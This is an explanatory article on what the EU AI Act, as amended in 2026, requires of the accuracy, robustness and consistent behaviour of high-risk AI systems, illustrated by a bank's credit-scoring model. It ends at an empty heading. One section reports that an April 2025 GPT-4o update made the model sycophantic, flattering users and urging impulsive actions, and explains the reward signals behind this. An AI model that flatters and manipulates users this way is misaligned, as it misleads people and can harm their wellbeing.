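# What the EU AI Act requires of the stability and trustworthiness of AI behaviour

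## How the AI Act regulates a system's behaviour

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. In July 2026 the Parliament and the Council amended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and called the 2026 amendment here. The Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. It bans a few practices, places few requirements on most systems, and regulates high-risk AI systems most heavily among those it allows. High-risk systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must "perform consistently" in all three throughout their lifecycle. The Act attaches no metric or threshold to either phrase.

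Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a machine-learning model, which it approved after the model did well in testing. Some months later, the share of applicants the model marks as too risky has jumped, and more of those it marked as safe are falling behind on their repayments. The bank wants to know whether the law required the model to keep behaving as it did in the tests or only to pass them. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan among the high-risk uses. The duties for such uses apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), a comparison of AI governance schemes.

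### A product-safety law

The Act regulates high-risk AI systems much as older EU laws regulate toys, machines and medical devices. *Recital 9*, part of the explanatory text before the Act's articles, links the high-risk rules to the New Legislative Framework, a common scheme for selling products in the EU that dates from 2008. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) explains that under this scheme the legislator writes only "essential requirements". Each names a result that the product must achieve. European standardisation bodies and industry experts then work out the technical detail in standards. Most of the standards for AI are still in preparation.

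This division of labour explains the missing numbers. A single accuracy threshold would hardly suit a credit scorer, an exam-marking tool and a surgical robot, so Article 8 ties compliance to each system's purpose and to the generally acknowledged state of the art. The omission is deliberate, but a bank that has to comply before the standards arrive must set its own numbers.

In the impact assessment for its proposal, the Commission said that rules requiring a product to work exist so that "substandard operators need to improve their procedures", as quoted in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025). It was answering an objection it had raised, that makers already have every commercial reason to ensure their products work. For credit there is arguably a better reason. A bank notices the loans that go bad but rarely learns that an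 applicant it refused would have repaid, so its commercial interest guards against bad loans much better than against mistaken refusals.

Nolte and colleagues trace the requirements to the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which a group of experts appointed by the Commission wrote in 2019. Those guidelines described technically robust systems as ones that "reliably behave as intended while minimizing unintentional and unexpected harm". The Act turned part of that ideal into a condition for selling or using a high-risk system in the EU. Under Recital 9, EU rules on data protection, consumer protection and non-discrimination continue to apply in full, so a credit-scoring system could meet every requirement of the Act and still be unlawful.

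The Act's articles are binding, and so are its annexes, which contain lists and details that the articles refer to, such as the list of high-risk uses in Annex III. The recitals give the legislator's reasons and impose no duties, but lawyers use them to interpret unclear articles. Frohnapfel and colleagues describe the usual method of interpretation, which starts with the literal words of a provision, then considers the provisions around it, and then the legislator's goal, using recitals and preparatory documents as evidence. National law is generally no help because EU law gives its terms their own meaning, and there is no case law on rules that do not yet apply. A provider interpreting a word as open as "consistently" therefore has little to rely on beyond the text, its context and its purpose.

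### Who answers for the system, and for what

Most duties in the Act fall on either providers or deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the Act's definitions, defines a provider as one who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. If the bank in the illustration licensed its scoring system from a software company that sells it under the company's name, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the bank built the system and runs it under its own name, it is both. The provider must ensure that the system meets the technical requirements, while the deployer must chiefly use it as the provider intended. Frohnapfel and colleagues point out that a deployer who substantially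 modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's responsibilities.

The Act's performance requirements are relative to a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider means it for, including the context and conditions of use. Article 3 defines performance as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose". The provider sets that purpose in the instructions for use, the technical documentation and its sales materials, so a careless claim in a brochure can widen the range of uses in which the system must perform well. If these documents describe a credit score for salaried borrowers and the bank applies it to the self-employed, poor results for the self-employed are not obviously the provider's failure.

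Frohnapfel and colleagues limit the provider's responsibility to applications that it can reasonably foresee. They rely on the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, under which a provider must ensure protection for the conditions of use that it can reasonably anticipate. The principle is sensible but gives the bank little guidance. A bank can foresee that a recession will happen but not when, and no provision settles how severe a recession a credit-scoring system has to withstand.

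The provider is responsible for a system, which includes more than a model. In the bank's case, the model is the trained mathematical object that estimates an applicant's risk of default from their data. The system also includes the feed from a credit register, the code that fills in missing values, the cut-off beyond which the bank refuses a loan, and the screen on which a loan officer reads the result. Recital 97 makes this distinction, describing models as essential components that need others, such as a user interface, to become systems. The passage concerns general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and have their own chapter in the Act, but Nolte and colleagues take the wording to apply to models generally.

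The Act regulates only general-purpose models in their own right. A model that only scores credit, for example, is regulated only as part of a system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) stresses that when a provider builds a high-risk system on another company's general-purpose model, the Act regulates both the model and the system, and the two companies have different obligations.

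The distinction matters for stability because a system's behaviour can change while the model inside it stays the same. If somebody lowers the cut-off, or the credit register starts reporting monthly instead of yearly income, the pattern of refusals changes at once. Machine-learning research mostly measures models, so its test results cover only part of what the provider is responsible for. Nolte and colleagues conclude that a provider must assess each component individually and then combine the results into a judgement on the whole system. They base this on the Act's cybersecurity paragraph, which names training data, pre-trained components, inputs and the model separately. The reading is plausible, but they acknowledge that it is difficult in practice because protective measures can interact, and components that pass individually may still fail together.

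### Behaviour as something to specify

Software engineers distinguish a system's function, which is the task it performs, from its non-functional properties, which are the qualities of its behaviour while it performs that task. The function of the bank's system is to take a loan application and return an estimate of risk. One non-functional property is robustness, which here means that the score should barely change when a clerk mistypes one digit of a postcode. Another is transparency, which concerns whether the loan officer can tell what the score means and when to distrust it. Two systems may perform the same function and differ greatly in both properties. Accuracy is harder to classify, since a scorer that is usually wrong hardly performs its function, but the Act groups it with robustness and cybersecurity and requires an appropriate level of each.

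An engineer can often check a function with a yes or a no. Non-functional properties come in degrees, so a testable specification gives each one a measure and a limit, for instance an answer within two seconds for 99 requests out of 100. "The system shall be robust" has neither, so nobody can test it as written. The Act leaves much of the choice of measures and limits to the provider. Article 9, in the consolidated text that *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces, requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the intended purpose. Because the thresholds must be set in advance, a provider who picks one after seeing the results has not complied.

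### Why learned behaviour moves

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules. If a bank's program refused everyone whose debts exceeded half their income, it would give the same answer to the same application until somebody changed the rule. A machine-learning model gets its rule from data instead. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the records of past loans, so the model is reliable only to the extent that new applicants resemble past ones.

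Often they do not. Distribution shift is a difference between the data that a model meets in use and the data on which its developers trained and tested it. A little notation makes the effect plain. Write $x$ for an applicant's data, $y$ for what happened (repaid or defaulted) and $f$ for the model. If we take accuracy in its simplest sense, the share of correct predictions, then its value under a distribution $P$ of applicants and outcomes is

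$$A_P(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,f(x)=y\,].$$

Testing estimates this quantity for the distribution that the test data came from. In use, applicants come from another distribution, $Q$, and $A_Q(f)$ may be much lower than $A_P(f)$ even though $f$ has not changed. A test certificate for the model therefore partly reflects conditions at the time of the test.

The shift can take several forms. A new mobile app may bring the bank younger applicants, which changes the mix of $x$. Or interest rates may rise, so that people with the same income and debts default more often than before, which changes the relation between $x$ and $y$. The bank can spot the first change in the applications, but it can detect the second only after repayments fall due, when it has already made many of the loans. A change in measurement can also cause a shift. Nolte and colleagues give the example of a hospital that upgrades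 its X-ray machine, which changes the images the model receives even though the patients and their illnesses are the same. A system's outputs can also alter the data it later receives, which is known as a feedback loop.

The usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent data, but retraining introduces another kind of instability. Frohnapfel and colleagues study predictive multiplicity, the fact that many models can reach similar overall accuracy while disagreeing about individual cases. Different choices in preparing the data or setting up the training change which people a model's errors affect. They emphasise that this is inherent in machine learning and not a sign of a careless provider. After retraining, the bank's overall accuracy may therefore stay the same while some applicants move from acceptance to refusal for reasons unrelated to them. Performance is then consistent on average,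 but Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the Act also concerns performance for individuals, since it requires information about a system's performance for specific persons. Article 13 weakens their argument because it requires that information only "when appropriate".

A system's behaviour can vary even without new data. Training commonly starts from random values, so two runs on the same loan records can produce slightly different models. Nolte and colleagues regard this variation as unavoidable. Generative models also usually pick each word at random from among the likely ones when answering, so the same question can produce two different answers.

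AI agents, systems that plan and carry out chains of actions with software tools, may also accumulate memories and adjust to the results of their actions. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently satisfy the Act if their behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. They deduced this from the legal requirements when the Commission's AI Office had issued no guidance on agents. The conclusion depends largely on the drift being "untraceable". Change alone does not breach the Act, because the Act's definition of an AI system allows for "adaptiveness after deployment".

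### Where the duties stand

Eight articles do most of the work of deciding which changes in behaviour a provider or deployer must prevent, detect or disclose.

- Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process, testing included, over the system's entire lifecycle.
- Article 12 requires that the system be able to record events automatically in logs.
- Article 13 requires instructions for use that help deployers interpret the output and state the accuracy they can expect.
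- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system in use, override its output and stop it.
- Article 15 contains the central requirement of appropriate and consistent accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
- Article 26 obliges deployers to follow the provider's instructions, to monitor the system's operation and, where they control the input data, to keep those data relevant and representative.
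- Article 43 governs conformity assessment, the check against the requirements that the provider carries out itself or, as *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) notes for certain systems, must entrust to an outside body.
- Article 72 requires post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects and analyses data on how the system performs once it is in use.

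## Deciding which rules apply and from when

Those eight articles bind only the providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems, so the bank has to know how its credit-scoring system is classified before it can tell whether any of them apply. The provider makes the classification, and national market surveillance authorities supervise it. Taken in order, the questions are:

1. Is it an AI system? The Act covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions.
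2. Does the provider intend it for a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, exam marking or credit scoring?
3. If so, does the exemption in Article 6(3) apply, for systems that pose no significant risk of harm? An Annex III system without the exemption is high-risk.
4. Is it a product, or the safety component of a product, under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, and does that law require an outside body to assess the product? If both are true, the system is high-risk whatever the answers about Annex III.

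The most complete official guidance is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, a seller of compliance software, reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The company expects market surveillance authorities to start from the Commission's interpretation, so a provider that departs from it should record its reasons.

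### The credit-scoring model

The bank's model is an AI system because it learned from past loans how to estimate risk from an application. A program that only applied a hand-written rule about debts and income would not meet the definition, although it might refuse mostly the same people.

Point 5(b) of Annex III covers systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, a law firm's commentary on the draft guidelines, notes an exception for fraud detection. Another law firm, William Fry, reads the guidelines to mean that a system that scores people's credit is high-risk whatever else it does, so the bank cannot use the exception by adding a fraud check to its scorer. A model that scores only companies is outside point 5(b), because companies are not natural persons.

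Banks also use models to calculate how much capital they must hold against their loans. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the Commission treats these models as typically out of scope, provided that the bank does not intend the same system for credit scoring. This may exclude fewer banks' models than it seems to, because Article 144 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation expects the internal ratings behind those calculations to play an essential role in approving credit, so a bank may well use one system for both purposes.

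The bank probably cannot rely on the exemption in Article 6(3), even if a loan officer makes the final decision. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that the 2026 amendment left the exemption unchanged. A system qualifies if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a completed human activity, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or performs a task preparatory to an assessment. The bank's strongest argument seems to be that credit scoring is preparatory. However, Cuatrecasas, a Spanish law firm, reports that under the draft guidelines a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation is not preparatory, and a credit score is an evaluation.

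The exemption also fails because a system with an Annex III use is always high-risk if it profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, where the term means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their economic situation or reliability. Credit scoring fits that definition, so the bank's system is high-risk however often the loan officer overrules it.

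A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment before release and register the system in an EU database. An authority can ask for the assessment at any time. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

### Products and safety components

A credit score is neither a regulated product nor part of one, so the bank can answer no to the last question. The Annex I route matters to makers of medical devices, lifts and toys, who must already comply with EU safety law.

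For these manufacturers, the difficult term is "safety component". Under the 2026 amendment, a component still qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of persons or property. But the amendment narrowed the first test to components that the provider intends to prevent or reduce such dangers. A new Article 6(1a) also excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as user assistance, service efficiency, convenience or quality control. According to Recital 7 of the amendment, the legislator made these changes because the old wording risked making more systems high-risk than the Act's approach could justify.

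A lift might have three AI functions. The first detects a hand between the doors, and it is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury. The second assigns cars to floors to shorten waiting times. It is not a safety component, because people only wait longer when it fails. The third varies the motor's speed to save electricity. It is still a safety component if a wrong output could make the car overshoot a floor with the doors opening, because Article 6(1b) covers any system whose failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety.

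The amendment narrows the class less than recital 7 suggests. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, makes the same point about the draft guidelines, under which a system can count as a safety component because of the consequences of a malfunction, whatever its stated purpose. To know whether the Act requires its system to be robust, a manufacturer first has to work out what happens if the system fails.

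Article 6(1c) also places a new limit on the second condition, that the product needs an outside assessment. An assessment does not count if it is required only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as the use of the radio spectrum.

Articles 8 to 15 do not apply directly to every high-risk product. Of the products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, only those under Section A are directly subject to the Act's requirements. The 2026 amendment moved machinery to Section B, which already included cars and aircraft. The Commission must now add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers given to it by the legislator. Those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act's. The maker of an AI-controlled industrial press will therefore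 have its accuracy and robustness duties set out in the Machinery Regulation, perhaps in different words, because the Commission has to reflect the AI Act's requirements rather than copy them.

For products that remain in Section A, a new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and obligations in Articles 17 to 25. It may do so only if the product's own safety law protects people at least as well and the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the delegated acts that set these limits, and the Parliament or the Council can block them. A medical device manufacturer may therefore learn only a year before its deadline how much of Article 15 it has to meet under the AI Act. Article 2(13) does not cover Annex III uses such as the bank's.

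### The dates

The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, mainly because the standards were late. The dates below come from the amended Act and a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Original bans in Article 5 | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models, including Article 55 | 2 August 2025 |
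| Transparency duties in Article 50, including the marking of generated content | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of content by systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| New bans on certain intimate and child-abuse imagery | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for Annex I products | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

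Some systems are high-risk by both routes, such as a medical device that also recognises emotions. Under the amendment, the provider of such a system must follow the conformity assessment in the product's own law. Article 113 sets the dates but has no rule for these systems, so the cautious course is to prepare for the earlier date.

### The grace period

The bank may not have to comply in December 2027. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the high-risk duties began falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly from that date on. The draft guidelines still give the cut-off as 2 August 2026, but the amendment changed it to the date the high-risk duties start, which is 2 December 2027 for the credit-scoring system.

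According to Recital 39 of the amendment, the date that counts for a product sold in many copies is when the first unit of that type and model reached the EU market. If a software company lawfully sells a bank one copy of its scoring system in November 2027, it can keep selling the system to other banks for years without certifying it, as long as the design stays the same. The exemption also covers deployers, so a bank that buys a later copy has no duty under Article 26 to monitor it. Only the bans in Article 5 and the 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities still apply.

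A significant change in design ends the grace period, and the provider must then comply in full, including with the conformity assessment. The Act's articles do not define such a change, but recital 177 of the original Act equates it in substance with a "substantial modification", which is either an unplanned change after release that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or a change of intended purpose. This test is hard to apply to older systems, because whether a change was planned depends on the provider's initial conformity assessment, and a system in the grace period may never have had one. Recital 39 of the amendment is also unclear about smaller changes, because it allows further sales while the design "remains unchanged" but ends the grace period only after a "significant change".

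If the bank retrains its old model every year on recent loans, it could argue that the design is the same because it keeps the type of model, the inputs and the training procedure. An authority could answer that a learned system's decision rule lies in its parameters, which retraining replaces. The bank's argument seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "design", but recital 177 supports the authority if the retraining affects how well the system meets the high-risk requirements. No court has ruled on the question.

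The grace period is also hard to reconcile with the Act's concern for consistent performance, because it depends on whether the design changes. An unchanged credit-scoring model can perform worse as borrowers and interest rates change, but the bank keeps the exemption however poor the scores become. Retraining the model to improve the scores might end the exemption.

### Behavioural duties outside the high-risk class

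Most AI systems are in neither annex. The Act regulates the behaviour of some of them all the same, but only in narrow respects.

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format so that others can detect that it is artificial. The technical solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. These terms apply to the marking rather than to the quality of the output, although Article 15 uses similar ones. For example, a watermark should survive cropping or compression, but the provider does not breach Article 50(2) if the quality of the images changes from one month to the next.

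Independent experts drew up a code of practice with practical steps for complying, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026 (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). The code is voluntary. Jones Day (2026) predicts in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* that it will become an important reference for showing compliance, though under recital 41 of the amendment such codes create no presumption of conformity. If the Commission finds the code inadequate, it can adopt common rules. The Commission also published guidelines on the transparency duties on 20 July 2026 (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*).

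The new bans in Article 5 come closer to a requirement of stable behaviour. They cover realistic intimate imagery of identifiable people without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. Under Article 5(1a), the bans apply to a provider only if it releases a system that is intended to produce such material, or one that does so as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" it. The safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse and correct misuse that the provider observes or others report.

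"Reliably" has no numerical threshold here either. Recital 12 of the amendment treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, which is a softer standard than the article's own wording. The word "reproducible" suggests that one isolated output does not make a system unlawful. But an image generator, high-risk or not, could put its provider in breach if it refused such requests in testing and began to grant them after an update. The duty applies only to this class of output.

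Article 55 applies to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity. Article 55 sets no level of accuracy or robustness and, unlike Article 15, does not require consistent performance.

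### A chatbot that changed character

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, shows how much this leaves out. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour can raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky conduct. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

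The change came from training. OpenAI rates a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely, so the relative weight of the signals shapes the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It also included changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

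OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update based on the favourable results. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

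None of this breached a stability requirement in the AI Act. The high-risk duties did not yet apply, and when they do, they will not cover a chatbot that is outside both annexes. No provision required OpenAI to set a limit on sycophancy in advance or to keep the model's manner the same between versions. OpenAI said it withdrew the update because of what it learned from monitoring and user feedback.

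The draft guidelines may bring more chatbots into the high-risk class than this suggests. In the European Commission's view, if a provider presents a general-purpose system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes it. A company that markets a chatbot for "any business task" and shows it ranking job applicants would, on this view, have to meet Article 15. Providers can object that the Act defines intended purpose by the specific context and conditions they specify, and that failing to exclude a use does not specify it. The Commission answers that without such a rule, a provider could avoid the high-risk duties by describing its system vaguely.

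Other duties could still apply to an update like OpenAI's. Article 5(1)(a), in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The distortion need not be intended, but the technique must be purposefully manipulative or deceptive, and OpenAI described the sycophancy as unintended. Article 55 began to apply only in August 2025. A provider that made a similar update today to a model with systemic risk would have to consider whether flattery on this scale endangers public health, though it would have no fixed limit to meet.

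Consumer law may be more useful. Article 19 of the Digital Content Directive, Directive (EU) 2019/770, limits how a company can change a digital service it supplies over time. The company may go beyond the changes needed to keep the service in conformity with the contract only if the contract allows this for a valid reason and the company clearly informs the consumer. The consumer can end the contract if the change harms their use of the service more than slightly. It is debatable whether a change in a chatbot's manner counts, but OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the April update, because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

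## Listing the properties the text requires

Once the bank knows that its credit-scoring system is high-risk, it needs a list of the properties the system must have. The Act spreads these over Article 10 and Articles 12 to 15. Under Article 16, the provider must ensure that the system has all of them. Deployers have a few duties of their own.

| Property | Articles | Who owes the duty | Words that set the strength | Number attached |
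|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 15(1), 15(3) | Provider | "appropriate" | None, but the provider must declare its own |
| Robustness | 15(1), 15(4) | Provider | "appropriate", "as resilient as possible" | None |
| Cybersecurity | 15(1), 15(5) | Provider | "appropriate", "resilient" | None |
| Consistency | 15(1) | Provider | "consistently" | None |
| Traceability through logs | 12, 19, 26(6) | Provider; deployer for logs under its control | "appropriate" to the intended purpose | Keep logs for at least six months |
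| Transparency | 13 | Provider | "sufficiently" | None |
| Human oversight | 14, 26(2) | Provider for the design; deployer for the people | "effectively" | Two people must confirm certain biometric identifications |
| Control of bias | 10, 15(4), 26(4) | Provider; deployer for input data it controls | "appropriate", "sufficiently representative" | None |

The two numbers in the last column concern record-keeping and staffing, not performance. Every high-risk system will still come with an accuracy figure, because the European Commission's *Article 15*, the official online text, requires the provider to declare one in the instructions for use.

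### How strict each word is

"Appropriate" is the most common qualifier. Under the European Commission's *Recital 74*, as under Article 8, what is appropriate depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, so the same accuracy score could be high enough for small consumer loans but too low for mortgages. The required level can also rise if better methods become generally acknowledged, even if the system stays the same. Nolte and colleagues conclude that a provider must regularly reassess how robust its system needs to be, because Article 9 makes risk management a continuous process. The provider need not achieve the best possible level, because Article 9 lets it balance its measures against one another and leave some residual risk, if that risk is acceptable.

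For robustness, Article 15(4) adds that a system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Nolte and colleagues treat this as the specific rule and "appropriate" as the general one, so the appropriate level of robustness is the highest possible. Taken literally, this would require the bank to keep improving robustness as long as any improvement was possible. That is hard to reconcile with the balancing in Article 9. It could also reduce accuracy, since some studies have found that making a model more robust lowers its accuracy on ordinary data, although others dispute that the two conflict. A more workable reading is "as resilient as possible given the other requirements". Under that reading, the bank would still have trouble defending the omission of a cheap and well-known safeguard, such as rejecting an application that gives the applicant's age as 200.

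For cybersecurity, Article 15(5) requires only that systems be "resilient", with technical solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Nolte and colleagues infer a slightly lower standard than for robustness, and suggest this is because providers can control errors and faults better than they can control attackers. This is only partly convincing, because Article 15(4) also covers faults in the system's environment. The bank can't control a credit register that sends corrupted records any more than it can control a fraudster.

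Robustness and cybersecurity differ in whether someone causes the problem on purpose. If a clerk mistypes an income and the score changes sharply, the system has a robustness problem. If a fraudster discovers that a certain job title turns refusals into approvals and sells the trick, the system has a cybersecurity problem, though the same weakness in the model may cause both. The EU's Cybersecurity Act, Regulation (EU) 2019/881, does not make this distinction. Nolte and colleagues point out that its definition of cybersecurity includes accidental causes, yet a certificate under that law can count as proof of cybersecurity under the AI Act.

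The 2026 amendment added Article 42(3), which refers to another route to compliance. A system that meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, is deemed to comply with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. According to Recital 19 of the amending regulation, this holds only as far as the product's declaration of conformity covers those requirements. A software company that sells a scoring system might benefit, but it would still have to show accuracy and robustness separately.

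The Act does not define "consistently" or attach a qualifier to it, but Article 15(1) requires systems to perform consistently only "in those respects", meaning accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Recital 74 refers to consistent performance in general, but the article is the binding text. If an update changed the explanations that loan officers see but left every score the same, the bank would have to check the new explanations against Article 13, not the consistency requirement.

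"Sufficiently" and "effectively" are easier to test than they look, because both refer to what people can do with the system. Its operation must be sufficiently transparent "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The bank could test this by asking its loan officers to interpret a sample of scores. Article 14 likewise requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must make this oversight possible, and the deployer must assign competent people to do it.

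The traceability that the Act requires may not be enough to explain an individual decision. Under Article 12, a system must be able to log events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and that support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The Act prescribes the minimum content of logs only for remote biometric identification, where they must include, among other things, the input data that led to a match. The provider of a credit-scoring system decides which events are relevant. A log that recorded errors and software versions but no individual applications might satisfy the letter of Article 12, but the bank could not use it to reconstruct why the system refused a particular person.

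The six-month retention period is also short for credit scoring. Borrowers may take years to default, so a bank could delete a log before anyone knew whether the score was right. In practice, banks must keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

The duty to control bias concerns data more than outputs. Article 10 requires the provider to examine its data for biases likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. Looking for bias may require sensitive information such as ethnic origin or health, which EU data protection law generally forbids organisations to process. The Act makes an exception for this purpose, which the 2026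 amendment moved from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a and extended to deployers. The exception applies only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough.

Article 4a also requires the user of such data to delete them once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends. This is sensible for privacy but makes bias harder to monitor over time. If the bank corrects a bias against an ethnic minority in 2028, deletes the data and retrains the model in 2029, it has to collect sensitive data again to find out whether the bias has returned.

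The consistency requirement also doesn't mention bias. It may cover some forms of bias indirectly, because Annex IV treats accuracy for specific groups as part of a system's performance, as Nolte and colleagues note. A model that became less accurate for women while its overall accuracy held steady could then count as inconsistent. Article 15(1) would probably not apply if the gap in approval rates between men and women grew but the accuracy for each group stayed the same.

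### What the text does not require

Neither "reproducible" nor "predictable" appears in Articles 8 to 15. Article 5(1a), the rule on generators of intimate imagery, does use "reproducible", but it describes a harmful output, and reproducibility counts against the provider. The requirements for high-risk systems omit four properties that an engineer or a customer might expect of a trustworthy system, although each is related to an existing duty.

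| Not required as such | Nearest duty |
|---|---|
| Identical outputs for identical inputs | Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) |
| Reproducible results | Test records (Article 11 and Annex IV) and logs (Article 12) |
| Predictability of single outputs | Oversight that can detect unexpected performance (Article 14) |
| A fairness threshold | Examining data for bias and mitigating it (Article 10) |

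Identical outputs are the most debatable of these properties. Suppose an applicant submits the same form to the bank twice in one afternoon, and the system refuses the first application and accepts the second. Article 15(4) requires systems to be resilient regarding "inconsistencies that may occur within the system". The two decisions seem to be such an inconsistency, but the requirement assumes that inconsistencies will occur and concerns how well the system copes with them. The Act also permits systems to keep learning after release, and a system that learned something between the two applications could legitimately answer differently.

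Even so, the accuracy requirement limits this kind of variation. Suppose the system predicts whether each applicant will repay, and that two runs on the same applicants disagree about a share $d$ of them. Each applicant will either repay or default, so wherever the runs disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the error rates of the two runs, it follows that

$$\frac{e_1+e_2}{2} \;\ge\; \frac{d}{2}.$$

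If the runs disagree about 4% of applicants, the average error rate is at least 2%. A provider that declares a very low error rate therefore implicitly commits itself to fairly stable answers. The bound is of little use for an ordinary credit scorer with an error rate of, say, 10%, because the runs could still disagree about up to 20% of applicants.

The Act does not require reproducible results, whether that means that training again on the same data yields the same model or that repeating a test yields the same figure. Annex IV requires the provider to keep test logs and dated, signed test reports, which prove that a test took place and what it found. If an authority repeated the test on a system with random elements, it might get a slightly different figure, which would not show that the first was false. A careful provider would store the data, the software version and the random seed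 (the starting value from which a computer generates its random numbers), because this often makes a test repeatable with little effort.

The Act also does not require anyone to be able to predict the system's answer in a particular case. Article 9 requires testing against "probabilistic thresholds", which concern rates over many cases. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", which suggests that the Act allows for outputs nobody predicted.

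On fairness, the Act sets no maximum difference between groups in approval or error rates. Article 10 refers to the discrimination that other EU laws prohibit, so the bank has to look for the limit in those laws. A single threshold would have forced the legislator to choose one measure of fairness. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in 2016 that a risk score cannot be equally well calibrated for two groups and have balanced errors between them unless the groups default at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

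### What was lost after 2019

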